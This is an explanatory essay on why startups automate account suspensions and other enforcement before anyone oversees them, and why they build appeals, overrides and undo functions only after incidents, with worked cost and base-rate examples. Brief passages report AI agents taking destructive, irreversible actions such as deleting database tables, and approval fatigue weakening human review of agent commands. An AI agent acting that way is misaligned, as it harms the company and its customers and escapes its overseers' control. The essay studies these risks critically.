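# Why startups automate decisions before oversight and build ways to reverse them only after a serious incident

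## What automated decision pipelines and reversal paths are

An automated decision pipeline is software that takes in signals about a case, scores it and acts without a person approving each action. Online companies use these pipelines to suspend accounts, block payments and remove posts, usually in volumes too large for manual approval. Miller and Ayu report in *Osprey* that the chat service Discord runs about 400 million events a day through Osprey, a rules engine it has released as open source. Bluesky, a social network with a far smaller staff, uses the same engine. Bluesky's rules produce more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day from about 45 million events, according to ROOST (2026), the organisation behind the open version.

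Some of those actions harm people who have done nothing wrong. A reversal path is any working process a company uses to find a wrong automated action, undo it and repair its effects. An appeal form does not count if nobody reads the messages sent through it.

### One suspension, from signal to reinstatement

Suppose a woman who sells printed T-shirts joins a small social network and posts a link to her shop. Her post reaches the pipeline as an event, a short structured record. In Osprey, this record can hold the action's name, account number, email address and internet address. The record is the signal, and the first thing that can go wrong is that the company misinterprets it. In September 2024, after two million people had joined Bluesky during Brazil's ban on X, its automated systems registered a surge of reports about the letters "KKK". According to Platformer's *Inside Bluesky’s big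 growth surge*, some Portuguese speakers type a row of Ks to show that they are laughing.

Next the pipeline scores the event, using either a rule that checks a written condition or a statistical model that produces a number, such as a link-spam score between 0 and 1. ROOST reproduces a rule of about 20 lines that Bluesky wrote against T-shirt spam. The rule labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a listed high-risk country and uses a known spam domain. An honest seller whose shop shares a domain with spammers could meet every condition. Osprey stores the results of each run in a searchable database, so an engineer can later find out which rule labeled her account.

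To act on a score, the company compares it with a threshold. A low threshold catches more abuse but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate users, payments or items that the system wrongly acts against. A high threshold produces more false negatives, which are abusive cases that the system lets through. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), by Wilson, Goh and colleagues at Meta, explains that operators usually fix a budget for one kind of error and then reduce the other as much as possible. It adds that even the best classifier known makes thousands to millions of mistakes on a large network. The log should record the threshold as well as the score, because thresholds change. In November 2024 Bluesky told its users that in child safety it had briefly favoured recall (catching as many violations as possible) over precision (being right about the ones it caught). As a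 result, it had wrongly suspended several users and was reinstating some of them.

Wilson and colleagues list actions ranging from a warning, through a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), to permanent loss of access. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) describes dividing cases by confidence, so that strong signals may trigger action at once while weaker ones go to a moderator. That year, 370,140 accounts received a temporary "needs-review" label, which gives moderators time to look. Automated takedowns were nearly always permanent because, according to Bluesky, it automates enforcement only where it has high confidence. The weak point is therefore the company's estimate of its own confidence. The log needs to include the time, the target, the rule behind the action and the state of the account just before it, because nobody can restore a state that wasn't recorded.

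The platform then sends a notice. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, recommends a simple method that many platforms use, which is to send a link that ties any appeal to the specific violation and fills in most of the data. The event-hosting company Luma works this way. Its *Account Review and Appeal Process* directs people to the link in the restriction email and rules out reversals through ordinary support email. If the notice lands in a spam folder, the seller may not know that she can appeal.

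An appeal is a request by the affected person to have a decision reviewed. The form records who is appealing and against what, and sometimes lets the person explain. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* requires people to log in with the banned account to reach the form, so someone who has also lost the login can't reach it. Longer forms also discourage people from finishing, as TSPA notes, and some companies want this because it reduces their workload. Because of these barriers, a small number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are accurate. In 2025, 267,509 Bluesky users appealed, under 1% of its user base. Bluesky correctly concluded that most decisions stand without challenge, but unchallenged decisions can still be wrong.

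The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in a reversal, has a different bias. According to TSPA, deliberate abusers seldom appeal, so the people who do are more likely to have a good case. The rate therefore does not measure the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Reviews usually use the same tools as the original decision. According to TSPA's guide, this keeps the two processes consistent, but a reviewer who has only the information used in the first decision is likely to repeat its mistake. The guide also advises caution about automating appeals, because they exist to catch errors made elsewhere. Companies mostly limit automation there to sorting appeals, making low-impact decisions and rejecting people who abuse the appeals system. At Bluesky, a person reviews every appeal. Companies need to log each outcome and the reason for it so that they can correct faulty rules.

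Reinstatement gives a suspended account back its access, data and standing. Access is the easiest of these to restore. When Microsoft permanently suspends an account, the owner forfeits licences, subscriptions, membership time and account balances, and a full reinstatement would have to return them all. It would also have to remove the "spammer" label, because a later rule could act on it again. TSPA describes accounts that are repeatedly restored and penalised when moderation and appeals decisions conflict. Microsoft takes about 14 days to decide an appeal, but some suspensions need no appeal. *I'll be back* (2021), a study of restored Twitter accounts, notes that Twitter lifted certain suspensions automatically after a set time.

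### Oversight and the forms of a reversal path

Oversight is the ability of a named person to see what the system does, judge it and stop or change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as monitoring plus intervention, and adds that it exists only when an organisation assigns people to it and trains them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for it to work. The overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, knowledge of when and how to act, enough self-control to follow through, and the intention to reduce the risk. An engineer who watches a dashboard of suspensions and knows when and how to lift one, but has no permission to do so, does not meet the first condition.

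Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which a person watches totals and trends and changes the system. One engineer responsible for thousands of decisions a day can manage only systemic oversight. Individual mistakes must then be corrected through the reversal path, which can take several forms.

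| Form | What it is | Who starts it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A request to have a decision reviewed | The affected person | A notice that arrives and a reviewer with time |
| False-positive queue | A list of probably wrong actions waiting for review | The company | A way to spot likely errors, such as a long clean history |
| Override | A control that replaces the system's decision with a person's own | An authorised employee | Permissions, and a log of who used them |
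| Bulk restore | The reversal of every action that one faulty rule caused | An engineer | A log that ties each action to its rule |
| Soft delete | Marking data as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a fixed period | Whoever notices the loss in time | Storage, and a delay long enough for someone to notice |

Unlike the rest, soft delete must be in place before the mistake. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, gives 15, 30, 45 or 60 days as common delays before final destruction. The 60-day delay reflects Google's experience that people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within that time. Google's standard for its programming interfaces gives a soft-deleted item a deletion time and a purge time, so that software can check how long the item can be recovered.

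### Stopping a system and undoing what it did

If an engineer switches off the T-shirt rule at noon, it suspends no more sellers, but those it suspended that morning remain suspended. A company can therefore have a good stop button and no way to undo the errors already made. The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems lists the ability to "override or reverse the output" separately from a stop button (European Commission, *Article 14*, July 2026 version).

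*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program doing the repair must already have the authority to write that state back. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A seller's suspension can meet the first two requirements but will often fail the third, because customers found the shop closed and bought elsewhere. The company can then only offer compensation, such as a refund or a credit, which reduces the loss without removing it.

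Restoring a saved state can also cause damage. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that it could erase legitimate work added after the mistake. In one case, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

### Enforcement against users and agents on a company's own systems

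The T-shirt seller's case is an example of the first of two settings, enforcement against users. The second is the use of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, including tools that change live systems. For example, a startup might give an agent access to its database and ask it to fix a fault.

Automated enforcement makes many small mistakes, each of which harms an outsider who has to persuade the company that something went wrong. An agent, by contrast, may run for weeks without trouble and then delete a database table. This harms the company itself, often along with its customers, and the company is likely to notice soon. An appeal can't bring the data back, so recovery depends on backups, soft delete and permissions.

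Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the company could not see everything its customers had built around the agents.

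Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 available tools by how recoverable their effects are, and placed 115 of the 203 that do more than read in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the rest moved towards harder recovery. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones because most of the calls agents make are for harmless operations. Undo functions for agents are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still.

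### What is particular to a startup

Large companies make all of these errors too, but a startup makes them with few staff and limited cash, and it has to show growth before its investors' money runs out. In November 2024, Bluesky had a core team of 20, 25 contract moderators and no revenue, according to Platformer. It had announced a $15 million investment the month before, and its user base had since grown by more than half. Bluesky decided to raise the number of moderators to 100. A startup that is short of money or time would have to rely more on software.

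### An invented company and its daily errors

In a hypothetical startup that runs an online marketplace, one engineer supervises a pipeline that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each about a different account. Of these accounts, 1% are abusive. The pipeline flags 90% of the abusive accounts, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and suspends every account it flags.

On an average day, then, 100 cases are abusive and 9,900 are legitimate. The system suspends 90 of the abusive accounts and misses 10. It also suspends 1% of the 9,900, which is 99 people who did nothing wrong. The share of suspensions that are wrong is

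99 / (99 + 90) = 99 / 189 ≈ 52%.

A system that wrongly suspends only 1% of legitimate users is therefore wrong in more than half of its suspensions. It is still right in 98.9% of all 10,000 decisions, and a founder could honestly quote that figure to investors.

The cause is the base rate, the share of cases that are abusive to begin with. Legitimate users outnumber abusers 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields as many suspensions as a high success rate among the abusers. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

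| Abusive share of cases | Legitimate users wrongly flagged | Right suspensions a day | Wrong suspensions a day | Share of suspensions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 10% |

The same software can therefore be tolerable during a spam attack and terrible in a quiet week. Security researchers have long known about this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day, two real intrusions and one security officer who probably had other duties. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson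 expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. Ignored false alarms harm no legitimate users, but the invented company's pipeline turns each false alarm into a suspension.

### The claim in two parts

The claim about startups has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that startups automate decisions before anyone has oversight of them, meaning the ability to properly see, judge and change them. The second is that startups build a way to undo those decisions only after a serious incident, which here means a failure costly or public enough to change what the company's leaders work on next.

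A startup that launched with a staffed appeal route and a tested override would be evidence against both claims. Such companies are hard to find in the public record because people have little reason to write about an undo function that works, so the documented cases probably lean towards failure. A fix that came after an incident may also have had a more ordinary cause. Google, for example, says its most popular productivity applications have soft delete because helping users who had deleted things by accident would otherwise have been an untenable amount of work.

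## Why one engineer is left to supervise thousands of decisions

In the invented marketplace, one engineer is responsible for 10,000 decisions a day. If the founders wanted a person to approve each one, and a reviewer needed two minutes to open an account, look at its history and decide, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on cases can finish 210, so the company would need 48 reviewers on duty. Because abuse continues at weekends and each reviewer works five days in seven, the company would have to employ about 67.

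The startup could save reviewer time by letting the software clear the accounts it scores as harmless and having a person check only the 189 suspensions. At two minutes each, those checks would take 6.3 hours, nearly the whole day of the one person the founders hoped to free by automating. Two minutes is a low estimate. A case could easily take ten if the reviewer has to read a seller's messages and compare her shop with known spam sites, and the suspensions alone would then occupy four and a half people.

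### The pressure to stay small

Startups have a financial reason not to hire more people to supervise automated decisions. According to Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, many founders and investors now judge a young company by its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) per full-time employee (Vereckey, *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*). Cheek compares Bolt.new, an AI app builder that had $1.3 million per employee in March 2025, with Bench, a bookkeeping company that made as little as $23,000 per employee before it filed for bankruptcy. He says founders whose figures looked strong at their last funding round are finding that investors now expect more. In Sifted's *Tiny teams, big revenue* (2025), Dinika Mahtani of the investment firm Cherry Ventures says investors see a big headcount at an AI-native company as "an orange flag".

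Some of the resulting companies are very small. *These AI startups are making millions with tiny teams* (McIntyre, 2026) describes Turbopuffer, an Ottawa company that says it is on track for US$100 million in revenue this year with 37 employees. Stan, which runs online shops for social media creators, has 60 employees and US$40 million in recurring revenue. Floqer, which organises customer data, has reached seven figures with nine employees, and one of its founders wants to build a billion-dollar company with fewer than 20.

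None of these companies is known to need 48 reviewers, but hiring that many would cut Turbopuffer's revenue per employee from about $2.7 million to under $1.2 million. Hiring five, enough to check the invented marketplace's suspensions properly, would cut it only to about $2.4 million. For Floqer, however, five more people would increase the staff by more than half. Investors' use of revenue per employee as a measure can therefore explain why no startup reviews every decision by hand, though it is a weaker excuse for a company with high revenue that reviews none.

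Journalists picked out these successes, and they may not be typical. A broader comparison in a Harvard Business School and INSEAD working paper, summarised in PYMNTS's *The Weekender*, found that AI startups had about 25% fewer employees than comparable companies, with more engineers, fewer managers and similar valuations. This mix of staff helps explain why the person watching the pipeline is so often an engineer, who probably also built it and has other software to maintain.

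A small team can still be expensive. Walker (2026) notes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-native companies spend as much as before or more, because the cost of using AI models replaces payroll. Measuring revenue per employee discourages hiring, but a founder who wants human review could pay an outside firm to review suspensions without lowering that figure, because contractors don't count as employees.

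Staffing also depends on the kind of customer. Lennard Schmidt, who founded the German startup Langdock, told Sifted that the less each user pays, the fewer people a company is likely to need, because users of cheap software don't expect to talk to anyone. They are also the users a company is most likely to suspend in bulk. Mahtani makes an exception for healthcare and finance, where companies can't skimp on compliance staff. Some founders simply like to hire. Stephen Southin told McIntyre that he plans to grow his imaging company from four people to roughly 200, even though those four do work that would have taken 20 at his last company.

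Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, is an extreme case. According to PYMNTS, Matthew Gallagher started it at home with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and it reportedly made $401 million in sales to 250,000 customers in its first year. His only hire was his brother. AI wrote the code and advertisements, answered customers and monitored the business, while outside companies supplied the doctors, prescriptions, shipping and compliance work. The chatbot reportedly invented prices and product lines. If one customer in a thousand wrote to it on a given day, reading those 250 conversations at two minutes each would take one of the brothers more than eight hours.

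Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* calls most of the newspaper profile that made Medvi famous "utter nonsense". In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading claims on a website carrying the company's brand. According to Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Medvi replied that the site was run by an affiliate, an outside marketer paid for sending it customers. Even if that is true, the two-person company had failed to notice what someone was publishing under its name.

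### What larger companies have

Larger companies can spread this work over specialists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers tasks such as testing a system for unfairness, explaining its outputs and documenting its failures. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The review finds that startups struggle with it more than large technology companies do. People in small firms recognised that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive and the pace of development left little room for it, and they had no dedicated team for it.

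The comparison with startups rests on six of the 161 studies, and most of the research consists of interviews, so it shows what practitioners report more than how often anything happens. It also covers appeals and overrides only indirectly. Responsible-AI teams at large companies are often severely understaffed and must work to deadlines set by product teams. In the early studies, developers who tested for fairness typically did so because of a public incident or because one colleague pushed for it. In studies published after 2023, many practitioners describe established in-house procedures. Waiting for an incident was thus common well beyond startups, and companies with enough staff have partly stopped doing it.

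*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021 and found that 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. The share was about 75% among startups with more than 50 employees and 60% among smaller ones. (Both figures are above 58%, so the breakdown by size presumably leaves out some respondents.) Because of their principles, 23% of the startups had turned down business and 21% had dropped training data.

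Only 6% of the companies approached had replied, and those with principles to report may have been more likely to do so. Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, later found that 59% of a larger sample had principles, based on 376 responses and a response rate of 8%. The share is fairly stable, but it is weak evidence of oversight, because a startup can refuse to sell to an authoritarian police force and still have nobody who can lift a wrongful suspension.

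### The case for automating

Consistency is one good reason to automate that has nothing to do with investors. Two reviewers may treat the same T-shirt seller differently, and one reviewer may be stricter before lunch than after. A written rule gives the same result for the same inputs, so when it is wrong, an engineer can reproduce the mistake and look for every account it affected.

Speed matters most against fraud. Someone with a stolen card can place dozens of orders in a few minutes, and if a reviewer checks them three hours later, the parcels may have already left. Software also works at night, when a marketplace that relied on people would need night shifts or have to wait until morning to stop spammers. One of Cheek's arguments to Vereckey for AI agents is that a company using them can easily operate around the clock.

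Automation can also spare staff from seeing violent or abusive images if the software removes most of them by itself. Human review is hard on the reviewers, and Deng and colleagues mention companies that have experimented with mental health support for the workers who label their data.

All of these arguments concern the first decision. A marketplace may need to freeze a suspicious account within a second, but a person can check the freeze that afternoon, as long as the company can still undo it. The advantages of software therefore justify letting it make each decision without waiting for a person, but they don't justify skipping human review afterwards.

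### What the engineer can see

A single engineer with no reviewers mostly checks decisions afterwards by watching a dashboard. It might show how many accounts the pipeline suspended, which rules caused the suspensions and how long each check took. It doesn't show how many suspensions were wrong, because nobody has examined them.

A total can stay the same while its parts change a lot. Suppose the number of abusive accounts in the invented marketplace halves, so the pipeline catches 45 instead of 90. On the same day, a badly written rule raises the number of legitimate users it suspends from 99 to 144. The engineer's dashboard still shows 189 suspensions, although the share that are wrong has risen from 52% to 76%.

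The company hears about some kinds of mistakes from outside more reliably than others. When a payment system misses a fraud, the cardholder usually complains to the bank, and the bank takes the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. From the chargeback, the company learns which payment was fraudulent and how much it lost. But a wrongly blocked customer often buys from someone else without complaining, so the company loses a sale and its records show a stopped fraud attempt.

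The same thing happens with suspensions. Suppose that users report eight of the ten abusers the marketplace misses each day, and that five of the 99 wrongly suspended people write in. The engineer receives more messages about missed abuse than about wrong suspensions, and could reasonably conclude that the system is too lenient, even though it wrongly suspends about ten people for every abuser it misses.

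If the engineer then lowers the threshold, the feedback may seem to support the change. Say the pipeline now misses only five abusers a day but wrongly suspends 198 people. Reports of abuse fall from eight to four, and complaints about suspensions rise from five to ten. The total rises by only one message, although 99 more people a day wrongly lose their accounts. Most of them bear the loss themselves, so it doesn't show up in the company's finances either.

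Retraining the model on past cases won't necessarily correct this. A payment the company allows eventually proves to be honest or fraudulent, but a blocked payment never goes through, so nobody finds out which it would have been. If the company counts every blocked payment as fraud, it trains the next model to repeat the last one's mistakes. Customer support is a poor substitute for the missing information. Deng and colleagues found that teams often rely on support channels and existing user research to learn about harm, but that these give only limited or indirect insight into it.

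### Watching and approving

People also have trouble supervising machines, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 essay about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch for failures, but people find it very hard to keep their attention on a process in which little happens. Operators who seldom do the work by hand gradually lose the skill they need when the machine fails.

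The marketplace's engineer may be worse off than Bainbridge's operators, who had usually run the plant by hand first. An engineer at a startup that automated its enforcement from the beginning may never have reviewed accounts, and so have little idea what an honest new seller looks like. Supervision is also extra work that founders easily overlook. Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024), in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, cite a study which found that robots in Japanese eldercare increased the work of the staff, who now had to set up, move, clean, update and oversee the machines.

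People who check individual decisions are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. They can also develop alert fatigue, which means they get so many alerts that they start ignoring them. Axelsson expected this of a security officer faced with mostly false alarms.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests at that time, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

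A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse as sessions went on.

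Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Users' settings are consistent with the experiment. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

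The engineer who tried to approve all 189 suspensions would be in a similar position. At two minutes each, the engineer would finish the fiftieth case after an hour and forty minutes and have more than four and a half hours left. Nobody has shown that attention falls at the same rate for suspensions as for code. But a company that adds an approval button to every suspension may record cases as reviewed by a person when nobody examined them closely.

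People do better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read them. Experience also changes how people supervise. According to Resilient Cyber, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They had moved from approving steps to watching the work, which suits a programmer who can see what the agent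 is doing. It suits the marketplace's engineer less well, because a wrong suspension looks the same as a right one on the dashboard.

### Choosing which decisions to read

The engineer can still learn a good deal by reading a few decisions chosen at random. If a share p of the decisions in some group is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n contains at least one error is approximately

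1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Of the 10,000 decisions, 99 (0.99%) are wrongful suspensions. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the engineer must read about 300 decisions at random, which takes ten hours. But about 52% of the 189 suspensions are wrongful, so reading four of those at random gives about the same chance. Reading five takes ten minutes and raises the chance to about 98%.

The sample has to be random. Cases that drew complaints have the same bias as the overturn rate, and the easiest suspensions to pull up, such as the most recent, may all come from a single rule.

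The calculation also assumes that the engineer recognises every wrong suspension they review. An engineer who catches only half of the errors would need to review ten suspensions for the same 95% chance. One who catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved on a quite different task, would need to review 41, which would take 82 minutes. Hiding the system's score until the engineer has reached a verdict could reduce automation bias, and a short daily sample leaves less time for fatigue.

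To decide whether a rule needs changing, the engineer has to know roughly how common errors are, and they can't learn that from finding one error. Reviewing 20 random suspensions a day for five days takes 40 minutes a day and gives an estimate of the share that are wrong to within about ten percentage points. Errors become harder to find as the system improves. If the pipeline wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate users, about 10% of its suspensions would be wrong, and the engineer would have to review nearly 30 to be reasonably sure of finding an error.

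A sample of suspensions contains no missed abusers, because all ten are among the 9,811 accounts the pipeline left alone. The engineer would have to read more than 2,500 of those accounts, which would take over 80 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding one. But victims and banks tend to report missed abuse anyway. An engineer with 40 minutes to spare learns more by reviewing suspensions, where most mistakes would otherwise go unreported.

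## Why startups postpone building a way to undo decisions

The engineer can read a sample of suspensions to estimate how many sellers the marketplace is wrongly suspending, but this doesn't reinstate them. The founders can either build a way to reverse suspensions now or wait until something goes badly wrong.

Let C be the cost of building the reversal path now. If the founders wait, there is a chance p of a serious incident. The company then bears a loss L, mostly refunds and departing customers, and pays R to build the same path in a hurry. R is larger than C because engineers have to drop other work and sort out damaged accounts while customers are complaining. Building now is the cheaper choice for the company if

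C < p(L + R).

Say C is $30,000, or about two months of an engineer's time, p is 10%, L is $100,000 and R is $60,000. The expected cost of waiting is 10% of $160,000, or $16,000. This is less than C, so founders who consider only the company's money will wait. Building would pay off only if they put the chance of an incident above 18.75%.

Suppose the incident is a faulty rule that suspends 3,000 sellers in the weeks before Christmas, and each of them loses $300. Together with the company's own $100,000, the total harm is $1 million. The expected cost of waiting is then 10% of $1,060,000, or $106,000, and building is worthwhile if the chance of such an incident is above about 2.8%. The founders' arithmetic was correct, but it left out the $900,000 that the sellers would lose.

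The formula slightly overstates the value of the reversal path because it assumes the path would prevent the whole loss. If the path prevented only half, waiting would still cost the company $11,000 more than having the path, and everyone together $56,000 more, so the answers stay the same. The chance p is the least certain number, and founders who have had no incident may well set it too low, since wrong suspensions rarely show up on a dashboard.

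### The chance of closing first

A startup may also close before the incident happens. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 74.9% of information-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating after one year and 44.3% after five, compared with 79.6% and 50.6% in the whole private sector. More recent figures are similar. The Kauffman Foundation (2026) found that just over three quarters of new businesses survived their first year in 2025, and Rim (2025) reports in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* that 51.6% of firms founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later.

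Suppose the 10% chance of an incident covers the company's first five years, and the incident is equally likely to happen at any time in that period. At the information sector's survival rates, the company has about a 63% chance of still being open when the incident happens. This lowers its expected cost of waiting from $16,000 to about $10,100.

But a company that has closed can't suspend anybody, so the expected harm to sellers falls in the same proportion. The total drops from $106,000 to about $67,000, which is still more than twice the cost of building. Founders who say that the company may not exist in two years have a fair reason to spend less on reversal. In this example it doesn't justify spending nothing. (These statistics cover every kind of new business, and startups that spend investors' money to grow quickly may close at a different rate.)

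A shortage of cash is a better excuse for postponing the work. The company has to spend the $30,000 now, but it may never lose the $160,000. If it has $90,000 left and its next investment depends on launching a new feature, two months of the engineer's time could decide whether it survives.

### Harm the company cannot pay for

The company might never pay the sellers' $900,000 for two reasons. The sellers may have no legal claim, in which case the company owes them nothing, or they may have a claim that the company is unable to pay. Economists call the second situation the judgment-proof problem, after Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose $30,000 either way.

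In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care x to take, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)H.

If the party's assets A are smaller than H, it can lose only A, so a party that is indifferent to risk will minimise x + p(x)A instead. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and below a certain level it takes none.

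Suppose the marketplace's sellers could recover every dollar in court. If the company had $5 million in the bank, it would face the full expected cost of $106,000 and would build a way to undo decisions. If it had only $200,000, it could lose no more than that before closing, and it would then never pay for the late repair. Its expected loss would be $20,000, so it would wait. Building is worth the money only if the company has more than $300,000 to lose.

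Whether a startup builds a way to undo decisions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whatever precautions it took. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the marketplace has $400,000 and can spend $30,000 on a reversal path that would halve the chance of a ruinous claim. Under strict liability, building cuts the expected loss from $40,000 to $20,000, which is less than the reversal path costs. Under negligence, building counts as proper care and removes the whole $40,000, so the company builds. Shavell found this advantage for negligence in a model where care takes effort but doesn't use up money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found more care under strict liability when care does cost money, so negligence may not give the stronger incentive to a startup that has to pay engineers.

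Good evidence that the problem is real comes from oil drilling rather than startups. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance against damage that exceeded their own assets. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. Part of the improvement came from small companies that cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. The study behind that report, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

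Compulsory insurance might not work as well for software. According to Shavell, it improves care when insurers can observe a company's precautions and set premiums to match. When they can't, an insured company may take less care than an uninsured one that risks losing its assets. An insurer could ask a startup to show that it can restore its data, but would struggle to judge how attentively someone reads appeals. Shavell (2005) also points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance and minimum-asset rules can keep worthwhile companies out of the market. Startups would be among the most likely to be excluded, because they usually have few assets.

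For wrongful suspensions, the judgment-proof problem is probably the smaller of the two. Few people sue over $300, so most of the $900,000 would never become a claim, and a rich marketplace would ignore these losses as easily as a poor one. The problem is more relevant to AI agents. If a startup's agent deletes a business customer's database, that customer may have a contract, a lawyer and a claim larger than the startup's total assets.

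### The case for waiting

A young company's product changes quickly. The founders might spend $30,000 on a tool for reinstating sellers, then turn the marketplace into a payment service within the year, where the worst errors are frozen payouts. If the tool has only an even chance of suiting the incident that eventually comes, its expected value halves, to $8,000 for the company and $53,000 for everyone.

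Software companies have long released products with known faults and repaired them afterwards. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) explain this by the cost of a patch, which is nearly the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Releasing early and patching later is therefore more profitable in a larger market. In their model, customers can also benefit, and a monopolist releases its software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

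A single correction to a faulty suspension rule protects every future seller, but it does not reinstate those already suspended. Unless the company can reinstate them in bulk, the cost of doing so grows with their number.

Security researchers have worked out more precisely when waiting makes sense. In the "iterated weakest link" model of Böhme and Moore (2010), a defender protects an asset against a set of possible attacks, each with its own defence. The defender knows what each defence costs but is unsure how hard each attack is to carry out. The attacker knows how hard each one is and, in every round, carries out the easiest attack still open, provided it is profitable. The defender can then buy the missing defence before the next round.

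Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for an asset worth $1 million, 25 possible attacks and a loss of $25,000 per attack. They compared a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can add defences later:

| Uncertainty about the attacks | Defences bought at the start, no later purchases | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, later purchases allowed | Rounds with an attack |
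|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

In one model, at moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait suffers more attacks but wastes less money on defences nobody would have tested. Waiting raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%. The defender bears all the losses the model counts, so even founders who took everyone's losses into account could sensibly leave some defences for later.

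British banks found it hard to predict how criminals would respond to a new security measure. As Böhme and Moore recount, the banks correctly expected that requiring a PIN in shops would reduce fraud there. But they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines, and online card fraud rose much higher than they had forecast.

The table gives less support for building nothing. Even at very high uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys three defences at the start. Only a very uncertain defender with no second chance buys none. Böhme and Moore also found that when defences require a large investment that can't be recovered, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them early. Defenders can also reduce their uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before release, which it treats partly as a way to find weak points.

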